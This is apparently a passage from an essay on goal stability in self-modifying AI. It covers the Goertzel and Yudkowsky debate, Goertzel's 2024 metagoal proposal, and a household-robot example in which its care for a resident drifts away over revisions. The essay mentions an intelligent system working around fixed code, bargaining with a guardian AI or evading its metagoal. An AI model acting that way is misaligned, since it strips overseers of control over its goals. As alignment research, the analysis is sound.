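0.2 / (0.2 + 0.01) ≈ 95%

and stays there however many revisions follow. Goertzel suggested something similar. People who often talk to one another tend to keep the same definitions of concepts, so an AI in constant contact with friendly people may keep a human idea of friendliness. He did not consider this a guarantee. It also requires an agent that accepts correction, which is the difficulty that external reference semantics is meant to solve.

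Goertzel continued the argument on the mailing list, writing that it is very hard to predict the stability of a complex system from first principles, as meteorologists had discovered with the weather. He suspected that the real study of goal systems would not begin until researchers had AIs about as intelligent as chimpanzees. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: supergoal stability*, replied that a mind trying to improve itself does not drift at random, and that anyone who thinks it does will overlook the forces that keep it on course.

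Deliberate repair does undermine the 37% figure, since an agent can undo an error it notices. But it can notice only what its present judgement counts as an error. For example, if a revision slows down its sorting procedure, the agent can detect this by timing the procedure. It will have more trouble detecting a change to its idea of comfort, because it will use the changed idea to decide whether anything is wrong.

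The argument for goal preservation also applies only to changes the agent itself chooses. Yudkowsky considers a population of AIs in which a program makes random mutations and keeps the best chess players. He expects the AIs' original goals, whatever they were, to collapse into winning at chess, because the selection test doesn't preserve any other goal. Training by reward also changes an agent without its approval, so the agent's reasons for keeping its goal may not affect how training changes it.

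### Which goals are likely to last

In an essay on the morality of AI, Goertzel (2002) argued that Yudkowsky was wrong to make being good to humans an AI's top goal. He thought that complex minds tend to organise themselves with abstract concepts above concrete ones, and that the abstract concepts have more control. Being good to humans is a fairly concrete goal, so he expected self-modification to soon overturn any arrangement that placed it above more general values, such as creating new things. He would instead put general values at the top and teach the AI to be good to humans as a consequence of them.

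Goertzel argued that a highly intelligent agent would probably not keep human welfare as its final goal. This is compatible with Bostrom's (2012) argument in *The Superintelligent Will* that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, because an agent could have a goal and later lose it. Goertzel acknowledged that his view rested on an unproven theory of mind and that no science yet existed for estimating such probabilities. He guessed that the risk of losing Friendliness was extremely high, while Yudkowsky apparently thought it fairly low.

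Goertzel's own system, Novamente, had a version of the satisfaction score. Its simplest goal was to increase the satisfaction of a part called the PleasureNode. Satisfaction rose when the system created new patterns, held a diverse set of patterns, or preserved old ones that had been useful. Programmers could define these conditions mathematically, but they had no formula for life or happiness. Goertzel planned to teach those values by letting teachers raise the system's pleasure directly when it was with living things or happy people. He thought these taught values were less likely to survive than the built-in ones.

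By this reasoning, the goal of maximising a satisfaction score should last very well, since few goals are more abstract. But a goal this abstract also places very few limits on the code that decides what counts as satisfaction.

Goertzel's experience with early prototypes provides some practical support for having several top-level goals. His team found it necessary to make health a goal in its own right, because an early system had to know immediately that using up all its memory was bad. A capable agent could in principle work out for itself that staying in working order would help it do other things. Under Yudkowsky's approach, the programmers would tell the agent that running out of memory makes it less able to be Friendly, and the agent would confirm this later. Both methods could protect the agent at first, but if protecting its memory ever stopped being useful, the agent would drop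 that goal if it were a subgoal and keep it if it were a top-level goal.

In 2012, Goertzel and a co-author recommended giving a general-purpose AI one or more relatively stable top-level goals, and expressing them through a network of related concepts. They preferred this to a goal of keeping a single quantity, such as energy, above some threshold. If the AI lost a goal, the related concepts might still influence it in much the same way. They wanted the top-level goals to include understanding the others better, so that the AI could balance them when they conflict instead of swinging back and forth between them. They also wanted the early stages of self-improvement to be slow, with a lot of human involvement.

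This advice is hard to reconcile with Goertzel's 2002 doubt about whether Friendliness would keep its meaning as the concepts linked to it changed. A network of concepts makes a goal harder to delete but gives it more ways to drift. A goal written as a single formula stays the same until somebody edits it, but one edit can change it completely.

Agents with human-like motivation have further ways to change their goals. When learning changes their concepts, it can change how a goal affects their behaviour. They may also edit their own motivations, or how they represent the world, to make their goals easier to reach. The household robot, for example, could lower the level of comfort it aims for, or widen its concept of comfort to include being asleep. Designers can probably rule out some of these changes, but each precaution makes other risks worse. Freezing the robot's concept of comfort would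 prevent it from drifting, but would also prevent the robot from learning that the resident hides her pain.

### Goals about how goals may change

Goertzel (2024) uses some mathematics to revisit the problem in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*. He doubts that unchangeable code or a guardian AI could constrain a system with human-level or greater intelligence, since the system could work around the fixed code or bargain with the guardian. He proposes instead to give the system a metagoal, which is a goal about how its other goals may change.

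One type of metagoal aims at goal stability. It directs the system to make each change in its goals smaller than the last:

d(G(t + N), G(t)) < c × d(G(t), G(t − N)), with c less than 1

Here G(t) is the system's goals at time t, N is a length of time, and d measures how different two sets of goals are. If c is 0.8 and the goals change by 10 units in one period, they must change by less than 8 in the next and less than 6.4 in the one after that. Goertzel expects random events to keep disturbing the goals, so the changes would settle at a low level without disappearing.

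The other type aims at moderated goal evolution. The designers choose a target for how much the goals may plausibly vary over a given period, and the metagoal brings the variation closer to that target. This limits how fast the goals change, but not how far they can move in total. With a target of 0.1 units a month, the goals could still move 1.2 units in a year if every change was in the same direction.

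The simplest version keeps the metagoal and the distance measure fixed. The others also let the system revise the metagoal, or both it and the measure, as long as these changes shrink too.

Goertzel relies on established theorems about fixed points, but only sketches the arguments that they apply to such systems. For goal stability, he uses the contraction mapping theorem. If each update, F, brings any two states closer by at least a fixed factor, repeating it leads from every starting state to the same final one. MetaMo's stability condition is the same except for a small allowance. Goertzel applies a version of the theorem to probabilities, and argues that the metagoal should make F bring states closer in this way on average.

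That step has a gap, because the metagoal compares an agent with its own past and the theorem compares two agents with each other. Suppose two household robots start with different weights for comfort, and each changes its weight by half as much at every revision:

| Revision | First robot's weight | Second robot's weight | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
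| 2 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.775 | 0.025 | 0.75 |
| Eventually | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |

Both robots meet the condition with c set to 0.6, yet their goals move further apart, so F does not bring states together. The second robot also ends up giving no weight to comfort. If F did bring all states together, every agent would end up with the same range of goals whatever its designers had chosen, so its goals would be stable but would not be the original ones.

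Goertzel lists seven ways his argument could fail. For example, the metagoal might have too little influence, rare events might cause large changes, or the system might gradually find ways around the metagoal. The distance measure could also miss the differences that matter.

For moderated goal evolution, he also offers a method based on Schauder's theorem, which guarantees under certain conditions that there is at least one fixed point, possibly several. Finding one, even approximately, could take a lot of computing, such as simulating many variants of the system. He argues that a system able to do this would have to understand itself well. He presents these ideas as a way to make good outcomes more likely, and calls for experiments.

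### When only the name of the goal survives

The household robot shows how a satisfaction goal could pass through every revision unchanged in name. Suppose each revision makes the code faster but also moves 1% of the remaining weight on comfort to learning. After 100 revisions, the weight on comfort has fallen from 0.6 to about 0.22, and the weight on learning has risen from 0.2 to about 0.58. The robot now compares reading the newspaper aloud with exploring the cupboards:

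| Plan | Predicted comfort, charge, learning | Original score | Score after 100 revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the newspaper | 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Explore the cupboards | 0.6, 0.3, 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The original robot reads to the resident. At the twelfth revision, its preferred plan changes to exploring, but its goal is still "maximise satisfaction".

The robot might accept all of these revisions while judging each by the formula it has at the time. A single revision moves at most 0.006 of the weight, which rarely changes a decision, so the faster code could easily be worth the change. Each version would approve the next, although the first would have rejected the last. A robot that looked far enough ahead would foresee the total change and refuse the first revision, or look for a way to get faster code without changing the weights.

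Goertzel's metagoal would not necessarily stop this either. Each change in the weight on comfort is 99% as large as the one before, so the series meets his condition if c is 0.995, even though the weight falls towards zero. A c below 0.99 would rule this out, unless the distance measure compared only the names of the goals, in which case the distance would always be zero.

Separate ubergoals for comfort, charge and learning would prevent this shift of weight within a formula, but the code that computes comfort could still change under the same name. In either design, the programmers could test each new version on a fixed set of plans and compare its choices with those of the original robot. Comparing it only with the previous version would miss most of the drift.
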